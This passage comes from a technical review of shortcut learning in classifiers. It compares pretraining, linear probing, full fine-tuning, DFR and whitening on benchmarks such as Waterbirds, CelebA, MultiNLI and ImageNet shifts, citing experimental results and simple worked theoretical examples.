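On Waterbirds, an ordinary ImageNet network that never trained on the dataset comes within three points of Group DRO's 91%, and the ConvNeXt exceeds it. Task training adds almost nothing to the ConvNeXt's features but adds 4.7 points for the ResNet-50. The earlier comparison gives 91.1% for what is nominally the same ResNet-50 measurement, which would reduce that gain to 2.9 points.

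Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds to conclude that pretraining has made feature learning unnecessary. Many Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k, so a network pretrained on that dataset doesn't need to learn new features to tell a gull from a sparrow. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining. This affects much of the literature, because Waterbirds is its most common benchmark.

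The CelebA results are less extreme. The best network without task training reached 88.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best network with it. Task training improved every network tested on CelebA, as well as on the satellite images and X-rays, where a network can't simply transfer what it learned from ordinary photographs.

The X-ray measurements are harder to interpret. The dataset has no healthy patients with a chest drain, so no balanced set can make the drain uninformative. Izmailov and colleagues therefore fitted the new head on all the held-out data. DFR raised worst-group AUC only from ERM's 68.8% to 71.6%. In FMOW the groups are regions, not combinations of region and label, so balancing them gives under-represented regions more weight but doesn't remove a shortcut. Both datasets are good evidence that task training improves features, but weaker evidence about shortcuts.

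Pretraining played a different role on MultiNLI, where BERT needed both pretraining and task training to learn the core feature. Without task training, the two BERT networks scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base from random weights, DFR accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 73.8% when they used both pretraining and task training. Pretraining gave the network a starting point from which it could learn, in a few passes through the data, how one sentence relates to another.

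But the network trained from random weights did learn the shortcut. A head fitted to detect negation words in its features had a WGA of 94.9%, against 83.6% for the pretrained network after the same training. This fits simplicity bias well, because spotting the word "never" takes far less training than judging whether two sentences contradict each other. Task training also made negation easier to decode in all four pretrained language models. On CelebA, though, it made gender harder to decode in many networks, so training on biased data doesn't always strengthen a network's representation of the shortcut.

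### Fine-tuning better networks on biased data

DFR accuracy is measured after correcting a network's head with group labels, which most people who fine-tune a pretrained model never do. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) measured accuracy without this correction. They fine-tuned all the weights of twelve networks on Waterbirds with ERM. Six were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, and six were ResNets. Each architecture had one version pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and another on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images), which Izmailov and colleagues call ImageNet-22k. The table gives WGA with the original head.

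| Network | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Transformer, small | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, tiny | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, triple width | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.5% | 75.1% |

Every network does better with more pretraining data, and the base transformer's WGA doubles. The larger transformers gain the most. With the smaller pretraining set, a larger transformer is hardly better than a tiny one. Data augmentation also differed between the transformers pretrained on the two datasets, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

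Ghosal and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the transformer architecture. Izmailov and colleagues' result counts against this, since a convolutional ConvNeXt with its original head reached 88.9% on Waterbirds, almost the same as the best transformer. The warning about bird species also applies here. In Ghosal and colleagues' CelebA test, which used gray hair instead of blond as the label, the larger pretraining set raised the base transformer's score only from 88.0% to 94.0% and lowered the ResNet-50's from 90.9% to 87.7%.

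### Pretraining helps with extrapolation

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, they argue that pretraining helps a network extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases within those data. For example, pretraining may help a classifier fine-tuned on daytime photographs do better on nighttime ones, but if most cats in the fine-tuning photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, the classifier will still learn to use the setting to tell them apart.

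Their argument starts from logistic regression. Let each training example have an input vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i = \pm 1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w^\top x$. Training minimizes the sum of the logistic losses $\ell(y_i w^\top x_i)$, with $\ell$ as in the previous section's toy example, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_i \frac{y_i}{1 + e^{y_i w_t^\top x_i}}\, x_i.$$

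The weights change at each step by a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is absent from the training data, meaning $u^\top x_i = 0$ for every $i$, then multiplying both sides of the update by $u^\top$ removes the sum and leaves $u^\top w_{t+1} = u^\top w_t$. The weights in that direction therefore keep their starting values however long training goes on.

In the directions that the training inputs do span, the opposite holds. The loss is strictly convex there, so if it has a minimum it has only one, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting point. Putting the two parts together, training ends at

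$$\hat{w} = w^* + w_{\text{init}}^{\perp},$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the training data and $w_{\text{init}}^{\perp}$ is the part of the starting weights that lies outside the span of the training inputs. Pretraining can affect the result only through $w_{\text{init}}^{\perp}$. For a new input that lies within the span, that term contributes nothing, and a pretrained classifier and a random one end up giving the same score.

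Some numbers may help. Suppose a classifier receives a bird feature $b$ and a background feature $g$, each $\pm 1$, and a night feature $n$, which is 1 at night and 0 by day. All the training photographs come from daytime, and the two classes are equally common. The bird feature matches the label in 90% of them, because the network sometimes misreads the bird, and the background matches in 95%, with independent errors. The loss is then lowest when the score equals the log-odds of the label:

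$$\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.10}\, b + \ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.05}\, g \approx 2.20\,b + 2.94\,g.$$

Gradient descent reaches these two weights even if it starts from a classifier that uses only the bird. The resulting classifier follows the background whenever bird and background indicate different classes, so WGA is 0%. The weight on $n$ never changes, because every term in its update is multiplied by $n = 0$. If random initialization set this weight to 6, the classifier would put every night photograph in the positive class, since the other two terms can't sum to less than $-5.14$. If pretraining set it to 0, the classifier would ignore whether a photograph was taken at night.

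The theorem describes a simpler setting than real fine-tuning. It requires the loss to have a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Large networks, however, often fit their training data perfectly. The theorem also treats pretraining as a choice of starting weights over fixed inputs, whereas a real pretrained network supplies the features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the theorem for intuition and rely on experiments for the cases it doesn't cover.

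### Testing the claim on images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use effective robustness so that a pretrained model doesn't score higher just for being more accurate in general. They first train networks from scratch and plot each one's accuracy on the shifted test set against its accuracy on ordinary test data. After a standard rescaling of the accuracies, the points lie close to a straight line. A pretrained model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy the line predicts from its accuracy on ordinary test data.

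They altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the changes introduce nothing new at test time:

- **Spurious tint.** Half of the training images have a colour tint specific to their class and the rest have a random tint. In the test set every tint is random.
- **Class frequencies.** Half of the classes are rare in training and common in the test set, and the other half are the reverse.

The other two versions introduce something new. One adds a tint that the training images didn't have, and the other turns the images upside down. Two pretrained transformers were fine-tuned on each version, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. Effective robustness was substantial for the new tint and the upside-down images, but close to zero for the spurious tint and the changed class frequencies. Fitting the head before the whole network, which can protect pretrained features from distortion,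 didn't help with the biases either.

There were two exceptions. With very low learning rates or few passes through the data, CLIP kept some robustness to the spurious tint, presumably because fine-tuning had hardly changed the model, but its overall accuracy was lower. The second exception was that pretrained models did better than the line predicted when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that learning from them was close to extrapolation.

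They also tested natural changes in the data, comparing 55 pretrained models with a baseline of 78 trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles the original, every pretrained model had an effective robustness of at most 1.80 points, including one with a billion parameters pretrained on two billion captioned images. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, some of the same models had much higher effective robustness.

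To check that novelty made the difference, they trained a classifier to tell sketches from ordinary ImageNet images and used it to pick out the sketches that could pass for photographs. Pretraining helped much less on these than on the other sketches. They found the same pattern in a set of renditions (paintings, sculptures and cartoons), and it held after they matched the photo-like images and the rest for difficulty. The synthetic tests are stronger evidence, however, because only 162 of about 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions were photo-like.

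*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) offers some independent support. It introduces a method that identifies shortcuts from a classifier's learned weights. The shortcuts it found persisted when the whole network was fine-tuned. They also affected other strong pretrained networks, reducing accuracy on the tested ImageNet class by up to 95%.

Pretraining can also add a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in images. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, and a network trained only on CIFAR-10 largely ignored them. In the theorem's terms, the pretrained network started with a weight on tennis balls, and nothing in CIFAR-10 changed that weight.

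### Fine-tuning on 64 images

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, only unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA with a training set of 64 images. They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the changes inside the hair region. Age, hairstyle and everything else in the picture then occur equally often with both labels. The set contains no men, so gender can't predict the label.

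CLIP fine-tuned on these edited images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, measured on the worst of the usual four groups, two of which are men. The same model fine-tuned on the whole CelebA training set had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust for their accuracy, but they needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy and generalized less well from women to men.

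The researchers initialised CLIP's classification head from the text descriptions "blond" and "non-blond", so the model could probably classify hair colour to some extent before it trained on any of the 64 images. This makes its failure on the full dataset more telling, because after fine-tuning on over 160,000 biased examples, it relied on gender about as much as a classifier trained from scratch. Training on an unedited set of equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, although the edited images worked better.

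### Why the two studies can both be right

Izmailov and colleagues find that pretraining largely determines how good the features are, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that it does not correct for bias in the fine-tuning data. These findings are compatible because the first study measures what a head trained on balanced data can decode from the features, while the second measures what a network learns from biased data. An ERM-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds scores 91.1% by the first measure and 68.9% by the second.

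Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with DFR on FMOW. Each method improved robustness, and combining them improved it more. Pretraining and DFR corrected errors on mostly different images, as one would expect if pretraining helps with newer images and DFR with under-represented regions.

This doesn't yet explain why WGA doubled with better pretraining when Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned on biased data without rebalancing it. Part of the explanation is that better pretraining can improve the features, which the theorem holds fixed. In the example with the bird and the background, if better pretraining raises the reliability of the bird feature from 90% to 99%, its weight rises from 2.20 to $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$, which is more than the background's 2.94. Because the bird feature is now more reliable than the background, the model follows it whenever the two disagree, and WGA rises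 from 0% to 99% with the same biased labels.

Effective robustness would hide some of this improvement because it excludes the gain on shifted data that usually accompanies higher accuracy on data like the training set. In the example, accuracy on data like the training set also rises, from 95% to 99%. Ghosal's base transformer improved similarly, with average accuracy rising from 85.9% to 96.8% and WGA from 44.6% to 89.3%. Effective robustness is useful for testing whether pretraining changes the usual relationship between the two accuracies, but someone who has to deploy the classifier will care about the WGA itself.

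Freezing the network tests this explanation more directly, because the biased data can then affect only the head. Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) ran this test on Waterbirds in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. They used ERM to train linear heads on the usual imbalanced training set, over frozen networks that included one pretrained to predict the hashtags of Instagram photographs. Worst-group accuracy reached up to 90%, about the same as with Group DRO, and larger networks with more pretraining data did best. On this dataset, then, good enough features can make even a head trained on biased data fairly robust.

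How prominent a feature is also matters, and not just how reliable it is. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point out that the usual penalty on a head's squared weights favours directions in which the features vary a lot. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, the penalty is proportional to

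$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

so relying on a high-variance direction costs little. Whitening, which rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated, removes this preference. On Waterbirds, it raised the WGA of a head fitted on biased data by 13.5 points without any group labels, although it added no information to the features. In the setting of Cohen-Wang's theorem it would have changed nothing, because an unpenalized loss with a single minimum gives the same predictions however one rescales the inputs. Real heads evidently fall outside that setting, and a pretrained network can affect them through the scale of its features. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the shortcut may not lie in the high-variance directions.

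All of these routes require some exceptions to the shortcut in the training data, because without them no bird feature could be more reliable than the background. To test how much pretraining helps as exceptions become rarer, Ghosal and colleagues removed increasing shares of the 56 images of waterbirds on land before fine-tuning two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. WGA fell steadily for both, though more slowly for the small transformer. With 90% of those images removed, leaving about five, the ResNet-50 was close to chance.

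## Is linear probing more robust than full fine-tuning?

Linear probing tends to beat full fine-tuning when the pretrained features are good and the test images differ a lot from the training images. This advantage doesn't reliably hold when the training data contains shortcuts. A head fitted on biased data can rely on the shortcut even though the pretrained network hasn't changed, and fine-tuning sometimes improves the core feature enough to offset the bias it picks up.

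The best-known case for probing is *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). Researchers already knew that fine-tuning usually does better than probing in distribution, on new examples from the same source as the training data. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning often does worse out of distribution, on examples from a different source, such as photographs after training on sketches. They also proved that it must do worse out of distribution in a simple model with good pretrained features.

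### Why fine-tuning can damage good features

Their model has two linear layers. The feature extractor is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features. The head is a list of $k$ weights, $v$, so the prediction is the number $v^\top B x$. Training minimizes the squared error between this prediction and the target. Linear probing leaves the extractor at its pretrained value $B_0$ and trains only $v$. Fine-tuning trains both by gradient descent, with steps small enough to treat training as continuous.

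Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the correct outputs in a vector $Y$. The loss is $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to the extractor is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

As with the linear classifier in the last section, each row of the update to $B$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so gradient descent never changes $Bu$ if the direction $u$ is perpendicular to all of them. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, but not the features of inputs in directions missing from that data.

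Leaving some inputs' features unchanged would be harmless if each kind of input had its own head, because those features are the good pretrained ones. But all inputs share one head, which ordinary fine-tuning starts at zero or at random values. Gradient descent then reduces the error by adjusting the head and the features together. The resulting head suits the altered features of the training inputs, but the network also applies it to the unaltered features of other inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Linear probing avoids it because it leaves all the features unchanged.

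### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the correct output is their sum, so the true weights are $(1,1)$. In every training input, such as $(1,0)$ or $(-2,0)$, the second number is 0. The pretrained extractor computes a single feature with weights $B_0 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which already point in the same direction as the true weights. The head is a single number that starts at 0.

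Linear probing only has to find the right scale, $v$. Fitting the training data requires $v/\sqrt2 = 1$, so $v = \sqrt2$ and the overall weights are $vB_0 = (1,1)$. These weights are correct for every input, including those with a non-zero second number.

Fine-tuning also changes the extractor, $B = (b_1, b_2)$. The second entry keeps its starting value of $1/\sqrt2$, since no training input involves it. To find the other two numbers, we can use the fact that gradient descent changes $v^2$ and $\|B\|^2$ at the same rate, so their difference stays at its starting value of $0 - 1 = -1$. When training has fitted the data,

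$$v^2 - b_1^2 - \tfrac12 = -1 \quad\text{and}\quad v\,b_1 = 1.$$

The solution is $b_1 \approx 1.13$ and $v \approx 0.88$, which makes the overall weights about $(1, 0.62)$. For the input $(0,1)$, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.62 instead of 1, although its training error is zero.

The size of the error depends on where the head starts. Starting it at 3 leads to weights of about $(1, 2.08)$, which overshoot. If it starts at $\sqrt2$, the value from linear probing, it already fits the training data, so fine-tuning leaves the weights at $(1,1)$. This suggests reducing the error by fitting the head with linear probing first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

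### The general result

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning that holds at every moment of training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

Here $w_\star$ is the vector of true weights, and the other quantities are as follows.

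- $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction in which they vary least. It is positive only if they reach every direction, including those missing from the training data.
- $\cos\theta_{\max}$ measures how far the directions that the pretrained features respond to extend outside the training data.
- $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$.
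- $\epsilon$ is the error of the pretrained extractor, measured as its distance from an ideal one.

In words, fine-tuning must make errors out of distribution if the pretrained features are nearly right, the test inputs go in new directions and the head starts in the wrong place. For the example above, the bound is 0.24 when the test inputs vary equally in all directions, and the actual error is 0.38. (The theorem formally requires a third input dimension, which we can add and leave unused.)

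The bound is useful only when the features are good, because its right-hand side becomes negative as $\epsilon$ grows. With perfect features, probing has no error out of distribution, while fine-tuning always has some. In distribution, fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the training data exactly, which no head on the frozen features can do.

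There is less theoretical support for probing first and then fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues proved that this avoids distortion, but only for the case where the pretrained features are perfect and there would be no reason to fine-tune. The evidence for the combined method is therefore mainly experimental.

### Ten changes of data

The comparison covered ten shifts between training and test data. In Living-17, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the test images show brown bears and polar bears. In DomainNet, the network trains on sketches and classifies photographs, clip art and paintings. Other shifts go from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe, or from ImageNet to four variants of it. The networks were a CLIP transformer for ImageNet and pretrained ResNet-50s for the rest. The table gives average accuracy.

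| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, but three of those eight account for most of the difference in the averages. These are DomainNet (79.7% against 55.5%), artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes (70.6% against 52.4%) and photographs that are unusually hard for ImageNet classifiers (45.7% against 27.8%). On the other five, probing led by 2.5 to 5.9 points.

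Fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two test sets that closely imitate the training data, by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1 and by 71.5% to 69.7% on ImageNet-V2. The theory predicts this, since such test sets contain little in directions absent from the training data. It also predicts that fine-tuning should win when the pretrained features are worse. Kumar and colleagues tested this by repeating the bear test and the tests accompanying it with an older pretrained network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 77.8% to 71% for fine-tuning and from 82.2% to 66% for probing, which put fine-tuning ahead.

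Stopping fine-tuning early made little difference. Even when the researchers used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and the learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%.

Fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the features of images like the training data by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of the other images, which show unfamiliar animals, by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. In the linear model, features in directions missing from the training data don't move at all, whereas here the features of unfamiliar animals moved nearly 90% as far as those of familiar ones. When fine-tuning started from a head trained by linear probing, the distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009, which is better evidence that an untrained head causes much of the movement.

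### How general is the advantage?

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, repeated three of the comparisons. Probing again beat fine-tuning out of distribution on Living-17 (81.2% against 71.7%) and on DomainNet (80.1% against 45.2%). On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning won on both shifts they tested. One was to STL, a similar collection of small photographs, where Kumar and colleagues had found probing ahead by 2.7 points.

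They attribute this to differences in how much the features need to change for each task. They compared features before and after training using a similarity score that equals 1 when nothing has changed. Probing followed by fine-tuning did well on Living-17 and DomainNet, with similarity scores above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning did best, with a similarity score of 0.68. They also note that Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, the network's pretraining data, so it has the same weakness as Waterbirds as a test of pretrained features.

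How people fine-tune a model may matter as much as whether they fine-tune or probe it. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a CLIP transformer on ImageNet, of the same size as the one Kumar and colleagues used. The two fine-tuned models scored almost the same in distribution, 81.3% in *StarFT* and 81.7% in the earlier study. But on the same four ImageNet shifts, the *StarFT* model averaged 59.1%, while in the earlier study fine-tuning averaged about 48% and probing about 58%. So fine-tuning doesn't have to do much worse than probing on these shifts, although the two papers differ in too many details to identify the cause of the improvement.

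Fine-tuning can still make a model much less robust. Kim and colleagues tested a larger CLIP transformer with zero-shot classification, which assigns each image to the class whose text description matches it best. Its accuracy averaged 72.0% on the four shifts, and fine-tuning lowered that average to 65.2%.

### Freezing the features when there is a shortcut

All of this concerns test images that contain something new. But in a shortcut benchmark, waterbirds and forests both appear in the training data, and only their proportions change at test time. In Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the damage occurs in directions that are missing from the training data, so we can't use it to predict which method will do better here.

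To see what freezing can do about bias, take the bird and background features from the last section, which match the label in 90% and 95% of the training images, with independent errors. Suppose first that the pretrained extractor outputs only the bird feature. A probe has nothing else to use, so it scores 90% on every group. Full fine-tuning can add the background to the extractor, and it will, since this lowers the training loss. With squared error it ends at a score of about

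$$0.32\,b + 0.67\,g,$$

where $b$ is the bird feature and $g$ the background. This classifier follows the background whenever the two disagree, so its WGA is 0%.

If the extractor instead outputs both features, a probe fitted on the biased data finds the same weights and also has a WGA of 0%. Freezing the extractor therefore protects a classifier only if pretraining left the shortcut out of the features. General-purpose networks usually represent backgrounds, gender and negation words quite well, because these are useful for other tasks.

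Freezing has a drawback too, since it prevents the network from learning a more reliable bird feature. In the last section's example, learning such a feature was enough to raise WGA from 0% to 99%. Which method is more robust on a real dataset depends on the relative size of these effects.

### Ordinary probes on CLIP

In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) measured how much a probe's weights matter by fitting different heads to the same frozen CLIP features on Waterbirds. They trained the ordinary probe on the biased data using ERM, without group labels.

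| Classifier | WGA, CLIP transformer | WGA, CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary probe | 72.3% | 61.4% |
| DFR | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Ordinary probe, background subtracted from the features | 88.2% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary probe, background erased from the images | 91.1% | 87.2% |

The first row shows that CLIP's zero-shot classifier is biased towards the background before any training on Waterbirds. The ordinary probe does much better, but remains 13 points below DFR with the transformer and 19 points below with the ResNet. Both use the same features, so this gap comes from the weights of the head. With the transformer, DFR barely lowers average accuracy, from 97.8% to 97.5%.

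For the fourth row, Dai and Joshi ran each bird's exact background through CLIP as a separate image and removed that component from the features of the bird picture. An ordinary head then did about as well as DFR. The method requires a copy of the background, which people rarely have for real photographs, but the result confirms that the features contained the bird information.

On CelebA, the ordinary probe had a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% with the transformer and 38.9% with the ResNet, while DFR reached more than 89% with both. Freezing the network didn't stop the head from relying on gender.

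*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct sign that probes learn shortcuts from the data. It compares zero-shot CLIP with an ordinary probe on three datasets. In the third, MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the training images show cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

| Dataset | Network | Zero-shot WGA | Ordinary probe WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
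| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 7.9% |
| Waterbirds | Large transformer | 26.5% | 65.9% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 11.9% |
| CelebA | Large transformer | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 75.4% |
| MetaShift | Large transformer | 93.2% | 84.6% |

In four of the six cases, fitting a head on the biased data lowered accuracy on the worst group. In three of those four, average accuracy rose, so someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that probing had improved the classifier.

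Zhu and colleagues' 7.9% needs some caution, because Dai and Joshi got 61.4% from an ordinary linear probe on a CLIP ResNet. Dai and Joshi trained their probe for one pass through the data, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained theirs for 100. Using the same frozen ResNet-50 and biased data, Zhu and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network that adjusts the features and a small module that learns the wording of the text prompts. Both had a worst-group accuracy above 61% on Waterbirds. The 7.9% therefore seems to come from how they trained the linear probe rather than from a limit of the features.

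Even rescaling the features can change the result by this much. Holstege and colleagues fitted heads on biased Waterbirds data after two kinds of preprocessing. Whitening beat standardization, which gives each feature the same variance but leaves the correlations between features in place, by 23.6 points of WGA. (Their ResNet-50 had already trained on Waterbirds, so these heads are refits and not probes of untouched pretrained features.)

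Their simulation shows how a head can fit all its training data and still rely on a shortcut. In the 1,000 training examples, the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time and varies on a scale five times that of the core feature. There are also many features of pure noise. The head classifies most examples by the shortcut, because a large-scale feature needs only a small weight. It then fits the exceptions, the roughly 10% of examples where the shortcut is wrong, by combining noise features that happen to single them out. The noise is useless on new examples, so the head gets new exceptions wrong. The same can easily happen with a head on a large pretrained network, since there may be thousands of features and only a few dozen exceptions.

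A strong pretrained network gives a linear probe limited protection against a spurious correlation when the training data contain no exceptions to it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* reports results for an ordinary probe on the large CLIP transformer, trained with the minority groups removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 43.2% on Waterbirds and 9.6% on CelebA.

### Comparing the two methods on group benchmarks

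On Waterbirds, linear probing and full fine-tuning perform about equally well when both learn from the biased data. With a ResNet-50, Darbinyan and colleagues' ordinary probe had a WGA of about 60%, at the low end of the 60% to 75% range for full fine-tuning. With much stronger pretraining, Mehta and colleagues' best probes and Ghosal and colleagues' best fully fine-tuned transformer both reached about 90%. These figures come from different papers, but they don't show the large advantage that probing had on DomainNet.

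When the head is trained on balanced data, fine-tuned features usually work better than frozen pretrained ones. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning improved DFR accuracy only slightly on Waterbirds but roughly doubled it for BERT on MultiNLI, so a frozen BERT is a poor choice for MultiNLI regardless of the data used to train its head.

Probing first and then fine-tuning doesn't solve the bias problem either. Trivedi and colleagues tested all three methods on composite images like those of Shah and colleagues. Each image combined a CIFAR-10 photograph, which defined the label, with a handwritten digit that agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. All three methods were prone to relying on the digit. The researchers then made the initial probe harder to fit using simple features, for example by training it on features altered to make its predictions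 less certain. This helped somewhat.

Fine-tuning on one dataset can also strengthen a shortcut that matters on another. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then tested it on Waterbirds using only text descriptions of the two classes. One method, FLYP, keeps CLIP's original training objective and turns the class names into captions. FLYP lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for waterbirds on land and 4.9 points for landbirds on water, while accuracy on both majority groups rose slightly. The effect depends on the method, since ordinary fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 27.1%.

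Probing is therefore safer than fine-tuning if the pretrained network already represents the core feature well and the test data will contain new kinds of input. Fine-tuning is better if the core feature is missing or weak, or if the test data closely resemble the training data. If the main worry is a shortcut in the training data, the data and method used to fit the head matter more than whether the rest of the network is frozen. In Dai and Joshi's experiments, replacing an ordinary probe with DFR gained 13 to 51 points without changing the features.

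### Shortcuts found in a probe's weights

If probes and fully fine-tuned networks learn the same shortcuts, researchers could find them with a probe, which takes little compute to train and is easy to inspect. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* presents a method for this, called BEE. CLIP turns text and images into vectors in the same space, so BEE can compare a phrase such as "firemen" directly with the weights of a linear head.

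1. Start the head with one weight vector per class, equal to CLIP's text vector for the class name.
2. Train the head on the labelled images. The weights drift away from the class names and towards whatever predicts the labels.
3. Collect words and phrases from automatic captions of the training images, and discard any that name a class.
4. Score each remaining phrase $c$ for class $k$ by $w_k^\top M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top M(c)$, where $w_k$ is the learned weight vector and $M(c)$ is the phrase's text vector. High-scoring phrases are likely shortcuts.

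No step of the method needs an example in which the shortcut fails. On ImageNet, the method linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". The test of this link used 1,000 generated images of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen but no fire truck. The CLIP probe classified every image in the first set as a peafowl, but only 5.3% of those in the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". Putting shrimp and pasta next to a Bernese mountain dog lowered the probe's accuracy on the dog from 99.8% to 10.6%.

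Many networks with all their weights trained on ImageNet also did poorly on the same images. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl with firemen, and a large vision transformer recognised 55.9%. These results are evidence that the shortcuts persist under full fine-tuning, and they suggest that the shortcuts come more from ImageNet than from CLIP. But the effect varies a lot. A ResNet-50 with different published weights recognised 80.1%.

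The paper's appendix also has a close comparison of the two methods, which the text doesn't discuss. Each of six networks appears in two versions with the same pretraining, one with only a linear head trained on ImageNet and one fully fine-tuned. The table shows how many points of accuracy each version lost when the misleading objects appeared.

| Network | Firemen, probe | Firemen, fine-tuned | Shrimp, probe | Shrimp, fine-tuned |
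|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet, 16GF | 21.7 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| RegNet, 32GF | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| RegNet, 128GF | 9.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | gained 13.4 |
| Transformer, base | 20.8 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 36.7 |
| Transformer, large | 2.6 | 7.9 | 27.5 | 6.7 |
| Transformer, huge | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 12.1 |

With the firemen, the fine-tuned version lost less accuracy than the probe in four of the six pairs, but with the shrimp, the probe lost less in four of the six. The largest RegNet is unusual because its fine-tuned version recognised only 54.4% of the dogs without shrimp and did better with them.

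Nearly all of these networks lost far less than the CLIP probe did. This may be partly because the researchers chose these scenes from shortcuts they had found in the CLIP probe. Two generated scenes are also a small sample of the shortcuts in ImageNet. Still, the two models in each pair share the same pretraining, unlike those in the Waterbirds comparisons across papers. The better method depended on the shortcut. Full fine-tuning nearly removed the effect of the firemen in all three RegNets but made two of them more sensitive to the shrimp.

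## Do larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts?

Larger pretrained models recognise objects better, but they don't consistently rely less on shortcuts. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested this on 194 public vision-language models, which learn to match images with captions as CLIP does. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images.

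All the tests used zero-shot classification, so any preference for the background must come from pretraining or from the wording of the captions. The captions for UrbanCars included "a photo of a sedan car" for urban cars and "a photo of a pickup car" for country cars.

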